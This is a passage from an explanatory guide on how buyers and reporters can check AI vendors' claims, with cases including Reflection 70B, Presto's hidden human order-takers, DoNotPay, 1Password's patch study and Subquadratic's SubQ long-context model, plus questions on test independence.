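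Sahil Chaudhary gave the fuller explanation about a month after the launch. His company, Glaive, had supplied the training data, and Shumer had a small investment in the company. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024) gives the announced scores and the ones Chaudhary got after fixing an error in the test code.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Announced (percent) | Corrected (percent) |
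|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 89.9 | 90.94 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 55.3 | 55.6 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 91 | 89.02 |
| MATH | Mathematics problems | 79.7 | 70.8 |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic | 99.2 | 95.22 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 90.13 | 87.63 |

A fall from 99.2 to 95.22 percent on school arithmetic means about six times as many wrong answers. Chaudhary denied that the service had ever used Claude and said it ran on Glaive's computers, which Shumer could not access. Chaudhary also apologised for launching without proper testing.

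An error in test code is a common and believable explanation for inflated scores, but it doesn't explain why the service seemed to be Claude. Chaudhary said some of the odd behaviour was reproducible in the model itself. Sceptics pointed out a month was long enough to train a new model to behave that way. Outsiders can't settle this now, because the hosted service left no public record of what was running on it in September. They can still check the scores, because Chaudhary released the weights, the training data and the test code.

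A buyer can ask whether customers will get the same system that is being demonstrated, and ask for its name and version in writing. If the model can be downloaded, the safest evidence is a test on the downloaded copy.

### Presto's drive-through

Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company in California, sold a voice system that took orders at drive-throughs. Restaurants used it every day, which looks like better evidence than a video. A sceptical investor could have driven up, ordered whatever they liked in an unusual accent, and received the right food.

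*In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes how Presto's voice ordering system worked. In the first version that used Presto's own technology, which reached restaurants in September 2022, software turned the customer's speech into text. Workers in places such as the Philippines and India read the text and entered every order, and the system then read a confirmation back to the customer. In a more advanced version that Presto began to pilot in June 2023, workers still entered about 70 percent of orders.

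Presto told investors in five filings that the product eliminated "human order taking". It also reported a "non-intervention" rate above 95 percent. That figure counted only interventions by restaurant staff, so an order that a worker in Manila typed in from start to finish counted as automated. An analyst who covered Presto's stock had thought that any human help counted as an intervention. Presto later disclosed that, even on its narrow definition, the average for its own technology was 85 percent.

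Presto made a further omission concerning its largest customer. Until September 2022, all its working units ran on speech technology from a supplier named Hi Auto, while Presto wrote of "our technology". Hi Auto also provided the performance figures for those units, and Presto had not checked them.

Managers knew the wording was a problem. In October 2022 one of them advised against using "automation rate" with customers because it implied that nobody was supervising. In January 2023 another objected that Presto was advertising its AI's accuracy to investors while people processed all the orders. The company corrected its statements only after it learned of the SEC's investigation. It settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC ordered it to stop such violations but, considering its poor finances, imposed no fine.

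A trial on the buyer's own cases would not have caught this, because the people entering the orders made the product more accurate. It would have been more useful to ask whether anyone helped, but the exact wording mattered. If an investor had asked, "How often do staff step in?", Presto could have answered "less than 5 percent of the time" by its usual definition. A better question is, "For what share of orders does any person, anywhere, including contractors, read, enter or correct something before the customer gets the result?" US prosecutors later accused the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of hiding similar workers from investors.

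A buyer can also look for indirect signs that people are doing the work. Software can usually handle a sudden burst of requests at three in the morning about as quickly as at noon, while a team of people may slow down. An overloaded server might also cause slow replies, so a delay is only a reason to ask again whether people are involved.

### NEO and the operator in the next room

In October 2025 the robotics company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid robot for the home, at $20,000 or $499 a month. Merritt (2026) reports in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* that NEO did none of the tasks on its own when Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried it. A 1X employee with a virtual-reality headset controlled it from another room. In Stern's account, quoted in the Daring Fireball blog post *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper*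 (2025), the robot took two minutes to fold a shirt and nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher.

The evidence here doesn't support the blog's claim that the product is a scam, because Stern knew about the operator and 1X told customers that people would help. 1X's order page, *NEO*, lists answering the door under "Autonomy" and laundry under "Scheduled Expert Mode", in which an employee assists remotely. The YouTube reviewer Marques Brownlee noted that 1X's launch video labelled the two scenes where the robot acted alone. Bernt Børnich, who runs 1X, replied that everything the video presented as AI was fully autonomous.

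A buyer should still read the terms closely. According to the order page, an employee can "remotely supervise" the robot, but in Stern's test the employee was operating it. OODA Loop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* (2026) notes that the company had not specified which functions would work without help. In a later press release, 1X claimed that NEO could turn any prompt into autonomous action, even with unfamiliar tasks and objects. That is a far broader claim than that NEO can open a door, and to support it the company would need to count NEO's successes on tasks that outsiders chose.

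Remote operation can be useful in itself, and recordings of it help train the robot's AI. Crowe (2025), in *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X’s NEO humanoid*, suggests that 1X sell NEO as a way for people to do housework from a distance, as long as the company discloses when someone is in control. Crowe describes most humanoid demonstrations as polished, scripted snippets.

Many robot makers don't say whether the robot in a video is acting autonomously or being steered by a person. In October 2026, Token Runner looked at ten videos from six companies. Three, all from Figure, stated that the robot was acting autonomously, and a fourth stated this for part of the video. Five said nothing either way, and the site could not check the last. The lack of a label is not evidence of either autonomy or human steering.

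### Questions to ask

Each of these questions deals with a particular way in which a demonstration can mislead.

| Question | What it can uncover | A useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the inputs? | Tasks that the vendor picked because they work, or that resemble the training examples | "A customer did, and here is the original request" |
| How many attempts did you make? | Failures that the vendor left out | "Twelve, and nine worked" |
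| Did anyone cut the recording or speed it up? | Long waits, retries and repairs | An uncut version with a clock in view |
| Did a person help, anywhere and at any stage? | Remote operators and hidden workers | A share of tasks, with contractors included |
| Is this the system that I would get? | A different model or a special version | A name and version number in the contract |
| May I supply the next input? | Rehearsed answers | "Yes, go ahead" |

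The last question is the most efficient one to ask in a live meeting, because the vendor has to respond on the spot. A reporter could bring a customer email, a page of a contract or a photograph that nobody at the company has seen. Five or ten such inputs are better than one, and the 20-trial test described earlier shows how many failures would refute an advertised rate. But unseen inputs don't reveal hidden helpers or substituted models, as Presto and Reflection 70B show, so the visitor still needs written answers about both.

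A vendor may have good reasons to refuse a visitor's test. A stranger's request could make a heavy robot dangerous, and a medical company can't load a visitor's patient records into its system without permission. The vendor can still tell the visitor how many attempts it made and who helped. If it didn't count its attempts, it doesn't know how reliable its product is, and a buyer should be suspicious of any success rate it gives.

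### When selection becomes deception

Vendors can fairly reply that every product launch shows the best examples. Large AI companies do this too. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, Chan gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 88.7 percent on the MMLU benchmark when it could reason step by step. OpenAI compared that with rivals' scores from tests without such reasoning, where GPT-4o scored 87.2 percent. OpenAI disclosed its method in a caption but did not make clear that the other models were tested differently. Chan argues that outright fraud is rare and that exaggerated claims are not always deliberate, since it is hard to know how well a model performs.

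Selecting the best result for a demonstration is not deceptive in itself. A bakery that puts its best cake in the window doesn't deceive customers as long as it made the cake and can make another like it. Viewers know that a launch video shows favorable results, and they can allow for that.

Viewers can't allow for what they have no reason to suspect, such as Presto presenting Hi Auto's technology under its own name. A viewer of Cognition's Upwork video could expect that the company had picked a job that went well, but not that the customer had asked for something other than the work shown. 1X, however, labelled the scenes in which its robot acted alone, so a careful viewer had enough information to judge the others.

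Demonstrations are hardest to judge when they show something real that rarely happens. Cognition's launch post handled this well for one video, in which Devin fixed a bug in an algebra program, a task from the SWE-bench benchmark. It also included Devin's success rate on SWE-bench, so anyone who read to the end could work out that the video showed one of the few successes. The post gave no success rate for the Upwork video, and the claim that Devin "could do those too" suggested that success was normal.

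A reasonable test is whether typical viewers would change their minds about buying if they learned what the vendor had left out. This is close to the legal idea of a material omission, and the National Advertising Division has objected to some demonstrations on similar grounds. Learning that a coding agent succeeds 90 percent of the time would probably change few minds, while a rate of 14 percent would change many. People will disagree about rates in between, and the acceptable rate depends on how serious a failure would be.

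Disclosure takes little effort, though. In January 2026 Figure released a four-minute video of its robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* specifies that there were no resets and no human intervention, but not whether there were earlier attempts. A caption such as "third attempt of five, real speed, no operator" would cover both points.

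## What does press coverage prove?

A news story is good evidence that a company made a claim on a certain date. Whether it is also evidence that the claim is true depends on what the reporter did to check it. This matters because many buyers and investors will read about a product in the news, and the vendor may then cite the story as proof that the product works.

### From press release to citation

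A hypothetical small company sells software for reading invoices, and its press release claims 99 percent accuracy. The table traces that figure from the press release to an investor who relies on it.

| Stage | What a reader sees | Who has checked the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Press release | "Our software reads invoices with 99 percent accuracy" | The vendor, perhaps |
| Paid wire | The same text on the websites of several news outlets | Nobody else |
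| Rewritten story | "The software, which is 99 percent accurate, launched on Monday" | Nobody else, unless the reporter did |
| "As seen in" badge | The outlet's logo on the vendor's website | Nobody else |
| Citation | "99 percent accurate", with the news outlet as the source, in an investor's memo | Nobody else |

Wire services such as Business Wire and PR Newswire distribute press releases for a fee, and many news sites republish them automatically. A vendor can therefore appear on a well-known outlet's website even if no journalist there has read the release, and the vendor's "as seen in" badge may refer only to that republished release.

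Rewritten stories do the most damage because they tend to drop the attribution. "The company says its software is 99 percent accurate" is true if the company said it, however accurate the software is. Without "the company says", the outlet is making the claim itself, and the next writer can cite the outlet in good faith. By Goldman's formula, even forty such repetitions do not change a reader's odds that the claim is true. Accusations spread in the same way, as did the thinly sourced story that 700 engineers had posed as the AI of Builder.ai, a failed London startup.

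Reporters who cover young companies often have little to go on besides the company's own claims, since few outsiders have used the product. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) covers 760 articles about AI that six British outlets published in the first eight months of 2018. Nearly 60 percent centred on companies' products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. The study didn't count how many articles repeated a false claim, and it predates ChatGPT, so it is only a rough guide to coverage now.

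### The robot lawyer

Joshua Browder launched DoNotPay in 2015 as a chatbot that helped people fight traffic tickets, and later expanded it to other legal problems. The ABA Journal, the American Bar Association's magazine, later wrote that the launch drew "much fanfare and attention". The magazine had added to that attention by naming Browder a "Legal Rebel" in 2017, as it notes in *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

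According to the FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*, DoNotPay's website carried videos of interviews with Bloomberg and The Daily Show, a satirical television programme. The interviews were real, but they are evidence only of what Browder said. One of his stated goals was to replace the "$200-billion-dollar legal industry" with AI. He could state that goal without evidence, but customers could easily mistake it for a description of the product on a website that also promised to "sue anyone at the press of a button".

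The website also displayed a quotation, credited to the Los Angeles Times, that called the robot lawyer's work "astonishingly similar" to that of human lawyers. The words came from a high-school student's opinion piece on High School Insider, a site where the newspaper lets young people publish their own writing. The quotation was real and only the credit was false. A reader could have found this by searching for the sentence and checking who wrote it.

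Readers also don't see the doubts that editors decide not to print. Legit, a legal technology newsletter, reports that in 2017 the technology blog Techdirt had a sceptical article about DoNotPay by David Colarusso, a lawyer and data scientist, but didn't run it.

In January 2023 Kathryn Tewson, a paralegal, paid $36 for a subscription and tried three of the service's legal tools, as she described in Techdirt's *The World’s First Robot Lawyer Isn’t A Lawyer*. The site promised her a defamation letter in one hour and a divorce settlement in eight, but two days later she had received neither. When she asked to sue someone in small claims court, she got a poor letter demanding payment instead. She had placed the defendant in Canada, but the letter didn't address which courts had jurisdiction. The debt dated from 2019 and might have been too old to sue over, and she was fairly sure that the sum,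 about $17,000, was above the small claims limit. The letter also offered a payment plan that nobody had asked her about.

Tewson had publicly criticised DoNotPay before she signed up, and she deliberately chose a hard case. One bad letter can't establish how often the service failed. Browder told her that the system had flagged her account because her activity didn't seem authentic, which may explain the two missing documents, and he refunded her money. She suspected that people were writing the documents, but he denied it, and her test could not settle the question. The letter is strong evidence against a narrower claim, though. In a complaint announced 20 months later, the FTC alleged that DoNotPay had advertised a service with the expertise to avoid problems over time limits, compensation limits and jurisdiction, all of which the letter had mishandled or ignored.

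Tewson could judge the demand letter she got from DoNotPay without any knowledge of AI, because she knew what a demand letter should contain. Other writers could then report her result instead of the company's claim, as the legal technology site LawNext (2023) did that month. Tewson (2023) recounts in *Kathryn Tewson's Techdirt Profile* that Browder cancelled a plan to use the AI in a real courtroom and said he would disable the legal tools. Gizmodo attributes the cancellation to threats from state bar associations. DoNotPay also changed its terms to stop users from testing the service, according to Techdirt's *AI Lawyer Has A Sad*.

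According to the complaint, DoNotPay had never tested whether its legal features worked as well as a human lawyer. Its employees had not checked the quality of the documents that most of these features produced, and it had hired no lawyers to do so. Years of interviews had not revealed this, though any interviewer could have asked which lawyers had checked the letters and how many they had read.

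The FTC (2025) finalized its order that January by a vote of 5 to 0. DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. Without sufficient evidence, it may not advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer. The company admitted nothing. It told Ars Technica that the complaint concerned a few hundred customers, out of millions, and services it had long discontinued. That answer addresses the scale of the harm but does not explain the lack of testing. In a concurring statement, Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson (2024) warned companies that "exploit media hype" about AI to expect a visit from the agency.

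### Reviews that only look independent

DoNotPay used a newspaper's name to promote itself, but a vendor can also arrange the praise itself. accessiBe sells accessWidget, software that is supposed to make websites usable for people with disabilities. In January 2025 the FTC alleged that the company had exaggerated what the software could do, and had formatted articles and reviews on other websites to look like the opinions of impartial writers without disclosing its connections to them. accessiBe agreed to pay $1 million.

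Readers who don't know that a reviewer has ties to the vendor will take the review as an independent opinion. The first thing to look for is a disclosure line at the top or bottom of the page. A missing line doesn't show that the review is independent, since accessiBe was accused of leaving out that disclosure.

Reviews are more useful when the vendor could not have chosen the reviewers. In 2021 NBC News interviewed blind people who said that accessiBe's software made some websites harder for them to use. They weren't a random sample, and people with complaints are easier to find than satisfied users. But they were describing their own use of a product meant to help them.

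### A story about eavesdropping

Cox Media Group, an American broadcasting company, launched a service called Active Listening in 2023, according to the online advertising trade site PPC Land (2026). The company told small businesses that the service listened in real time to conversations near smart devices and targeted advertisements at people who seemed ready to buy.

Reporters learned from Cox's own sales material that the company claimed to listen to conversations. 404 Media, a technology news site, wrote about Cox's marketing pages in December 2023 and published one of the company's pitch decks the following year. The first story presented the listening as a company claim. Cox soon said that its businesses did not listen to conversations, contradicting its own advertising.

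People had some reason to believe the advertising over the denial. The advertising sounded like a confession, and companies rarely confess to spying unless they have done it. But Cox wrote the pages for customers who would pay more if its devices could hear conversations, so it had an interest in making the claim. Many people also already suspected that their phones listened to them.

In May 2026 the FTC alleged that the service had not listened to anyone or used voice data. It alleged that Cox and two marketing firms had instead bought email lists from data brokers and resold them at a large markup, and that the advertisements didn't reliably reach the areas customers had chosen. The blogger Willison (2026) wrote that the FTC's release appeared to confirm that the listening had only ever been a marketing claim.

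A leaked pitch deck is excellent evidence of what a company tells its customers, but no better than an advertisement as evidence of what the product does. To find out whether Cox's Active Listening product actually listened to people's conversations, a reporter would have needed the supplier's contract, a former employee's account or a customer's audience list showing where each name came from. Customers could have asked Cox for that list.

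Quartz (2026) reports that the commission voted 2 to 0 to accept the settlements. The Desk's *FTC finalizes settlement with Cox Media over AI-based advertising product* (2026) reports that Cox pays $880,000 of the $930,000, and MindSift and 1010 Digital Works pay $25,000 each. The money is meant to compensate the businesses that bought the service.

### A company report in academic form

Companies can also publish their own research, which gives reporters more to work with than a press release. On 6 August 2026 1Password, which makes a password manager, released a paper on how well AI systems write security patches, the code changes that fix flaws attackers could exploit. 1Password is not a small AI vendor, and it claimed that other companies' AI writes these patches badly, but its paper spread the way a vendor's claim would.

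In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write 6,480 patches for six serious flaws in open-source software. They chose flaws that had needed complicated repairs and were too recent to be in the models' training data. They excluded 400 patches because the model seemed to have looked up the real fix, then sorted the rest.

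| Outcome | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Closed the flaw and changed nothing else | 26.0 percent |
| Closed the flaw but wrongly changed how the program behaves | 20.1 percent |
| Left the flaw open, added a new one, or both | 53.9 percent |

A writer can honestly get a failure rate of 54 percent or 74 percent from this table, depending on where the middle row goes.

Readers could easily miss that the finding applied only to complex flaws. The paper's title left out this restriction, as did the research page where 1Password advertised "scientific rigor" and reported that 54 percent of "AI-generated patches" failed. CyberScoop opened its story with a general finding about generative AI and mentioned the six complex flaws in the next paragraph. The subheading of TechRadar's *Shock horror* was about AI patches in general. A newsletter from SANS (2026), which trains security professionals,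 kept the words "recently disclosed, complex vulnerabilities".

Some of the coverage was the same article on different sites. Tarre (2026) reported the results for SecurityBrief in *AI patches fail to fix flaws, 1Password study finds*, which also ran on IT Brief UK and eCommerceNews Australia. A reader who found all three might have thought that three newsrooms had looked into the paper.

In September, Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, objected that some prompts had told the AI to apply the wrong fix or forbidden it to run tests, and that the models had used default reasoning settings instead of the highest. According to Wheeler's (2026) summary of this review in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide for software developers, Trail of Bits found that 2,634 of the 3,067 patches it counted (86 percent) blocked the attack that the researchers supplied. Trail of Bits acknowledged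 that this is far too generous as a measure of repair, since a patch can stop one attack and leave the flaw open to another. Neither 26 nor 86 percent can therefore be treated as the success rate on its own.

Misleading prompts explain part of the low score, but the models also scored low without them. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports a clean-fix rate of 31 percent when the models got only correct information and 15 percent when they got wrong information. The overall rate of 26 percent therefore depends on how many misleading prompts the researchers chose to include.

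Other faults in the study made the AI look better than it was. The two models graded the patches, including their own. Davi Ottenheimer's angry blog post *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (flyingpenguin, 2026) points out that these grades matched the researchers' own review only 65.9 percent of the time. For one flaw in the Linux operating system, 248 patches contained a known bug, and the models caught it in 24. If none of the other 224 already counted as having a new flaw, adding them would raise the share of patches with new flaws from 4.5 to about 8 percent. Ottenheimer took all this from the paper, which reports it around page 20, so "disinformation" is too strong a word. Any reporter who read that far could have found the problem.

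The paper also has no baseline for how often human programmers get such repairs right the first time, and the Linux maintainers' own first fix had contained the same bug.

Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, objected to the paper's academic form. The paper used the phrase "peer review" for comments from three people in the industry whom the authors thanked. It cited only 19 sources, mostly corporate blog posts, and reported "very little prior work", although Meta had already published a benchmark for AI patching. Hussain and other researchers had dismissed the paper in August, but didn't say so publicly until they saw that it had reached news coverage and security teams' plans. Some others who had noticed the problems later told Hussain they had kept quiet for fear of a backlash. As a result, the claim was public for about six weeks with few of the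 doubts on record.

The critics had interests too. Trail of Bits was OpenAI's partner in a patching programme that the paper had criticised, and all three authors and Hussain had previously worked there. These ties are a reason to check the critics' points, and readers can check most of them against the paper and the data 1Password released.

1Password replied that it welcomed criticism and that its constraints may have limited what the AI tools could produce. On 26 October it issued a revised edition whose title restricts the finding to "complex, novel vulnerabilities". The original claim continued to spread after the correction. Bressers (2026), in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, a podcast episode with one of the authors, praised the "very scientific approach" weeks after the rebuttals. On 2 December the headline of a Japanese news story, 山下 (2026), *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」*,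 called three in four AI patches defective. The story cited the revised edition but didn't mention the critics.

Wheeler's guide handled the same material well. It gives 1Password's figures, explains that they cover only complex flaws, and reports both the rebuttal and its weakness. It also adds a benchmark, PatchBench, on which the best AI system solved 59 percent of the tasks. Readers can reasonably conclude that people still need to check AI patches, and none of the percentages mislead them.

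### Reporting that worked

Tewson's approach of testing the product on a task she understood also works for newsrooms. CJR's *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* (2025) recommends that journalists design "fail tests" around the tasks they care about, because the benchmarks that AI companies publish rarely cover those tasks.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it emphasised the model's better visual reasoning. Columbia University's Tow Center tested whether the model could work out when, where and by whom a photograph had been taken, and found a slight improvement. Bellingcat, an investigative journalism group, tested whether it could find the location shown in a picture, and it did significantly worse than an older OpenAI model. Both tasks use visual reasoning, so a story that repeated OpenAI's claim would not have helped Bellingcat's researchers judge the model for their own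 work. These results are from 2025 and the models have changed since, but the tests are easy to repeat.

The BBC ran a similar test in early 2025. It asked four AI assistants 100 questions about the news and had journalists who knew each subject grade the answers. They found significant problems in about half of them. The BBC has an interest in the result, since the assistants compete with it for readers, but it published the number of questions and what counted as a problem, so others could judge the grading or repeat the test.

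The same method takes less work with a small vendor's single-purpose tool than with these large companies' products. A reporter who receives the invoice company's press release could borrow 20 old invoices from the newsroom's accounts department, which already knows what each one says. As with the 20 texts run through a detector, three or more errors would be good reason to reject the claim. If the software makes no errors, the reporter can write that it read 20 out of 20 invoices correctly and that the company supplied the 99 percent figure.

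## When does an outside test settle a claim?

A reporter can try an invoice reader on twenty old invoices, but few newsrooms could measure how much computing a language model does. Vendors often hire an outside tester for claims that are this hard to check. The test settles the claim only if it measured what the vendor claimed and the vendor could not influence the result. An independent test meets the second condition because the vendor does not control its tasks, scoring or publication.

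### A thousand times less computing

Subquadratic, a startup in Miami, announced its first language model, SubQ, on 5 May 2026. Its co-founder Justin Dangel wrote in *Introducing SubQ* (2026) that at 12 million tokens the design needs almost 1,000 times less "attention compute" than other leading models.

A token is a word or part of a word. Attention is the step that determines which other tokens matter to each token. The standard method compares every token with every other, so a text twice as long takes four times the work ("quadratic" growth). A text of 1 million tokens has about a trillion pairs to compare, and one of 12 million has 144 times as many. Subquadratic's method picks a small set of relevant tokens for each token and compares it only with those. If the set stays the same size, doubling the text only doubles the work.

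Many teams had tried this before, and the hard part is picking the tokens without too much computation. If the model has to score every pair to find the relevant ones, computation grows quadratically again. In *SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report*, Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Past about 52,000 tokens, its selector uses more computation than the attention it serves, and at 1 million tokens it uses 16 times as much. Subquadratic says its own selector avoids this, but it has kept the mechanism secret.

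Outsiders had good reasons for doubt in May. *Real company. Unverified claims* (Cuth, 2026) found that an unnamed third party had verified two of SubQ's scores and that nobody outside the company had checked the rest. Cuth also cited Magic.dev, a startup that announced a similar thousandfold saving in August 2024 and raised more than $500 million. Twenty-one months later, there was no public evidence that anyone outside Magic.dev used its model. An engineer quoted in The Next Web's *A startup says it cracked the maths bottleneck holding back AI* thought SubQ was either the biggest breakthrough since the transformer or "AI Theranos".

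### What Appen measured

Subquadratic turned to Appen, a company that sells training data and evaluations to AI developers. Six days after the launch, Bruccoleri and Sinanan-Singh (2026) published the first results in *Benchmarking Subquadratic's latest model & SSA Kernel*. They timed the new attention method against FlashAttention-2, a fast version of the standard one, on texts of 128,000 to 1 million tokens. When the text grew eightfold, FlashAttention-2 took about 67 times as long, while Subquadratic's method took 8 times as long. At 1 million tokens, the new method was 56 times faster and needed 62.8 times fewer operations.

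That is strong evidence that the work grows in proportion to the length of the text, at least up to 1 million tokens. The company's own timing on a different chip also gave a factor of 56. Both comparisons cover only attention, which is one part of the work a model does, so customers should not expect answers 56 times as fast.

The page has changed since May. At first Bruccoleri and Sinanan-Singh wrote that Appen had used only Subquadratic's API, which customers' software uses to send requests to the model. It is hard to see how anyone could time one component of a model that way. A later version adds that Appen reviewed the key code and ran the two methods side by side, which is more believable.

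In June, Sinanan-Singh and Rabbani (2026), in *Putting SubQ 1.1 Small Preview to the Test on Long-Context Retrieval*, reported a second round of testing, for which Subquadratic had "engaged" Appen. They hid one fact in a very long text and asked the model to return it, 50 times at each length. It succeeded every time at 1 and 2 million tokens, and 49 times out of 50 (98 percent) at both 6 and 12 million. With 50 trials, the true rate at 12 million could be anywhere from about 89 percent to nearly 100.

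Clubic's *Une startup affirme avoir une IA plus rapide et moins chère* (2026), a French news story, said Appen had tested nothing beyond 2 million tokens. Appen did test fact-finding beyond that length, but neither of its briefs gives a compute figure beyond 1 million. The compute figure for 12 million tokens comes from the company. Ramirez and colleagues report that at this length the model compares 0.13 percent of token pairs, or about 1 in 770. Extending Appen's measurement in a straight line gives a saving of about 750 times. The claim of "almost 1,000" therefore looks generous but not absurd, if the pattern continues.

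The 12-million result is also limited evidence of ability. Sinanan-Singh and Rabbani attribute it to a "nano variant", while Ramirez and colleagues report the same score under the larger model's name. The company had also trained its model on artificial retrieval tasks, so the test resembled its training data. Finding one planted fact is the easy version of the task. In Appen's May tests, on much shorter texts, the model scored 100 percent on single facts and 68 percent on the hardest test with several facts.

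### The borrowed starting point

Subquadratic made SubQ 1.1 Small by taking an open-weight model, which anyone can download, replacing its attention step and training the result further. This is common practice, but Dangel's launch post had described "a ground-up redesign of how attention works", and a reader could easily have thought that the company had trained the whole model from scratch.

Appen found that SubQ solved 89.7 percent of programming problems on the benchmark LiveCodeBench when it had four tries at each, close to the best models. Much of that skill may have come from the original model that Subquadratic converted, so the score alone does not show that the new attention does no harm. To show that, a tester would run the original and the converted model on the same tasks, as ARC Prize did when it swapped out parts of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. Outsiders cannot do this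 because Subquadratic has not named the original. The comparison matters because early versions of SubQ lost knowledge as they got better at retrieval, according to Ramirez and colleagues.

Will Depue, an independent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, told The Next Web that the company may have built something real and useful, but he did not think the public evidence showed that it had solved the quadratic problem.

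### Savant, and where the claim stands

On 2 December 2026 Subquadratic put a newer model, SubQ Savant, on general sale (*Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model*, 2026). Savant accepts 4 million tokens, a third of the length announced in May. Alex Whedon, who now runs the company, said he wanted customers to get used to the very large window first. Dotson (2026) reports in *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model* that an expansion to 12 million tokens will follow.

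The May claim combined several statements, and they now stand in different places.

| Part of the claim | Best evidence | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention work grows in proportion to the text | Appen's timings and operation counts | Well supported up to 1 million tokens |
| Almost 1,000 times less attention compute at 12 million tokens | The company's own figure, about 770 times | Plausible, but Appen did not measure it |
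| The model finds a fact in 12 million tokens | Appen, 49 out of 50 | Supported for one planted fact and a small variant |
| No loss of quality from the new attention | Good scores on general benchmarks | Open, because nobody can compare it with the original model |
| Customers can use 12 million tokens | Savant, at 4 million | Not yet true |

Appen tested earlier models, so its results do not automatically apply to Savant. The scores in Savant's launch post are the company's own, including 92.6 percent at 4 million tokens on RULER, a set of 13 retrieval tasks.

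Anyone can check part of this claim because the model is on public sale. Subquadratic charges $0.10 per million tokens of input, so filling the window costs 40 cents and twenty trials cost $8. A reporter could plant a different fact in each of twenty sets of documents large enough to fill the window, then count how many the model misses. Single facts are among the easier tasks in RULER, so a model that really scores 92.6 percent should have only about a 1 percent chance of missing five or more.

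Customers can also time the responses. Subquadratic says that Savant starts answering after 10.28 seconds at 1 million tokens and after 45 seconds at 4 million, about four times as long. If quadratic work dominated the wait, it would be closer to 16 times as long, or 164 seconds. However, Subquadratic could also shorten the wait for long requests by giving them more machines.

Tests that Subquadratic did not arrange are scarcer. On 14 May, LayerLens (2026), an evaluation company, promised to run SubQ on the same benchmarks as the 200 other models on its platform and publish the results. Subquadratic (2026) announced this as a partnership and also agreed to use LayerLens's paid product. The closest thing to an independent result is for another model, Snap. Subquadratic's product page, *SubQ Snap 1.1*, shows Snap tied with two rivals at the top of an index from Artificial Analysis, the firm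 that tested Reflection 70B. Snap makes quick yes-or-no and multiple-choice decisions on up to 384,000 tokens, so its rank is not evidence about performance at 12 million tokens.

### What makes a test independent

Appen describes its work for Subquadratic as fully independent and signed an attestation to that effect. A reader can examine such a statement by asking four questions about the test.

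**Who paid?** A tester that depends on vendors' fees has a reason to please them. A paid result can still be true, and a little-known vendor may have no other way to get a test, but the payment should at least be public. In January 2025, Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of the problems. A contract had kept Epoch AI from disclosing this earlier.

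**Who picked the tasks?** A vendor that picks the tasks can leave out the ones its system does badly on, without changing any scores. Appen used well-known benchmarks, which limits this risk. On the retrieval benchmark MRCR, it reported only the hardest tier.

**Had the vendor seen the questions?** Held-out questions, which the vendor has not seen, are the best protection against tuning a model to the test. Many of Appen's tests used public benchmarks, whose questions and answers anyone can study. LiveCodeBench offers more protection because it keeps adding new problems from programming contests.

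An outside test is stronger evidence if the tester is free to publish a bad result. Suppose a weak product passes a test one time in ten, by luck, and a good product passes nine times in ten. If the vendor can commission five tests and suppress the failures, a weak product has a 41 percent chance of getting at least one pass to advertise, and a good product is almost certain to get one. An advertised pass is then only about 2.4 times as likely for a good product as for a weak one. If every result were published, each pass would be nine times as likely for the good product.

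Even the largest companies have resisted letting outside testers decide what to publish. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, summarises a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had pressed for strict control until at least 5 October. Only weeks before, both had promised reviewers freedom. Two people who knew about the talks told Reuters that the companies feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to review and approve reports by new ones. OpenAI replied that it was not asking to approve entire reports. It said that it normally removes confidential details and that evaluators may tell readers about any large cuts.

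A vendor can reasonably cut a paragraph about how its system works to protect a trade secret, but that is a poor reason to withhold a score, because a score reveals almost nothing about the method. A buyer who receives a commissioned test can ask to see the contract's clause on publishing results.

### The face recognition test anyone could look up

A vendor can't hide a bad result if a public body publishes every result. IntelliVision, a California company, sold face recognition software for products such as home security systems. It claimed to have one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and "zero gender or racial bias". When the FTC challenged both claims in December 2024, much of the evidence was already public.

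The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, lets any developer submit face recognition software for free testing. NIST runs the software on its own computers, using photographs the developer has never seen, including visa photographs and police mugshots. It counts how often the software matches photographs of two different people and how often it fails to match two photographs of the same person. It then publishes the error rates under each developer's name, with separate figures by sex and region of birth.

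IntelliVision had submitted its software to NIST for testing. According to the FTC's complaint, its algorithms were not among the hundred best that NIST had tested as of December 2023, and their error rates differed by sex and region of birth. A security company choosing a supplier could have found both facts by looking up IntelliVision in NIST's tables.

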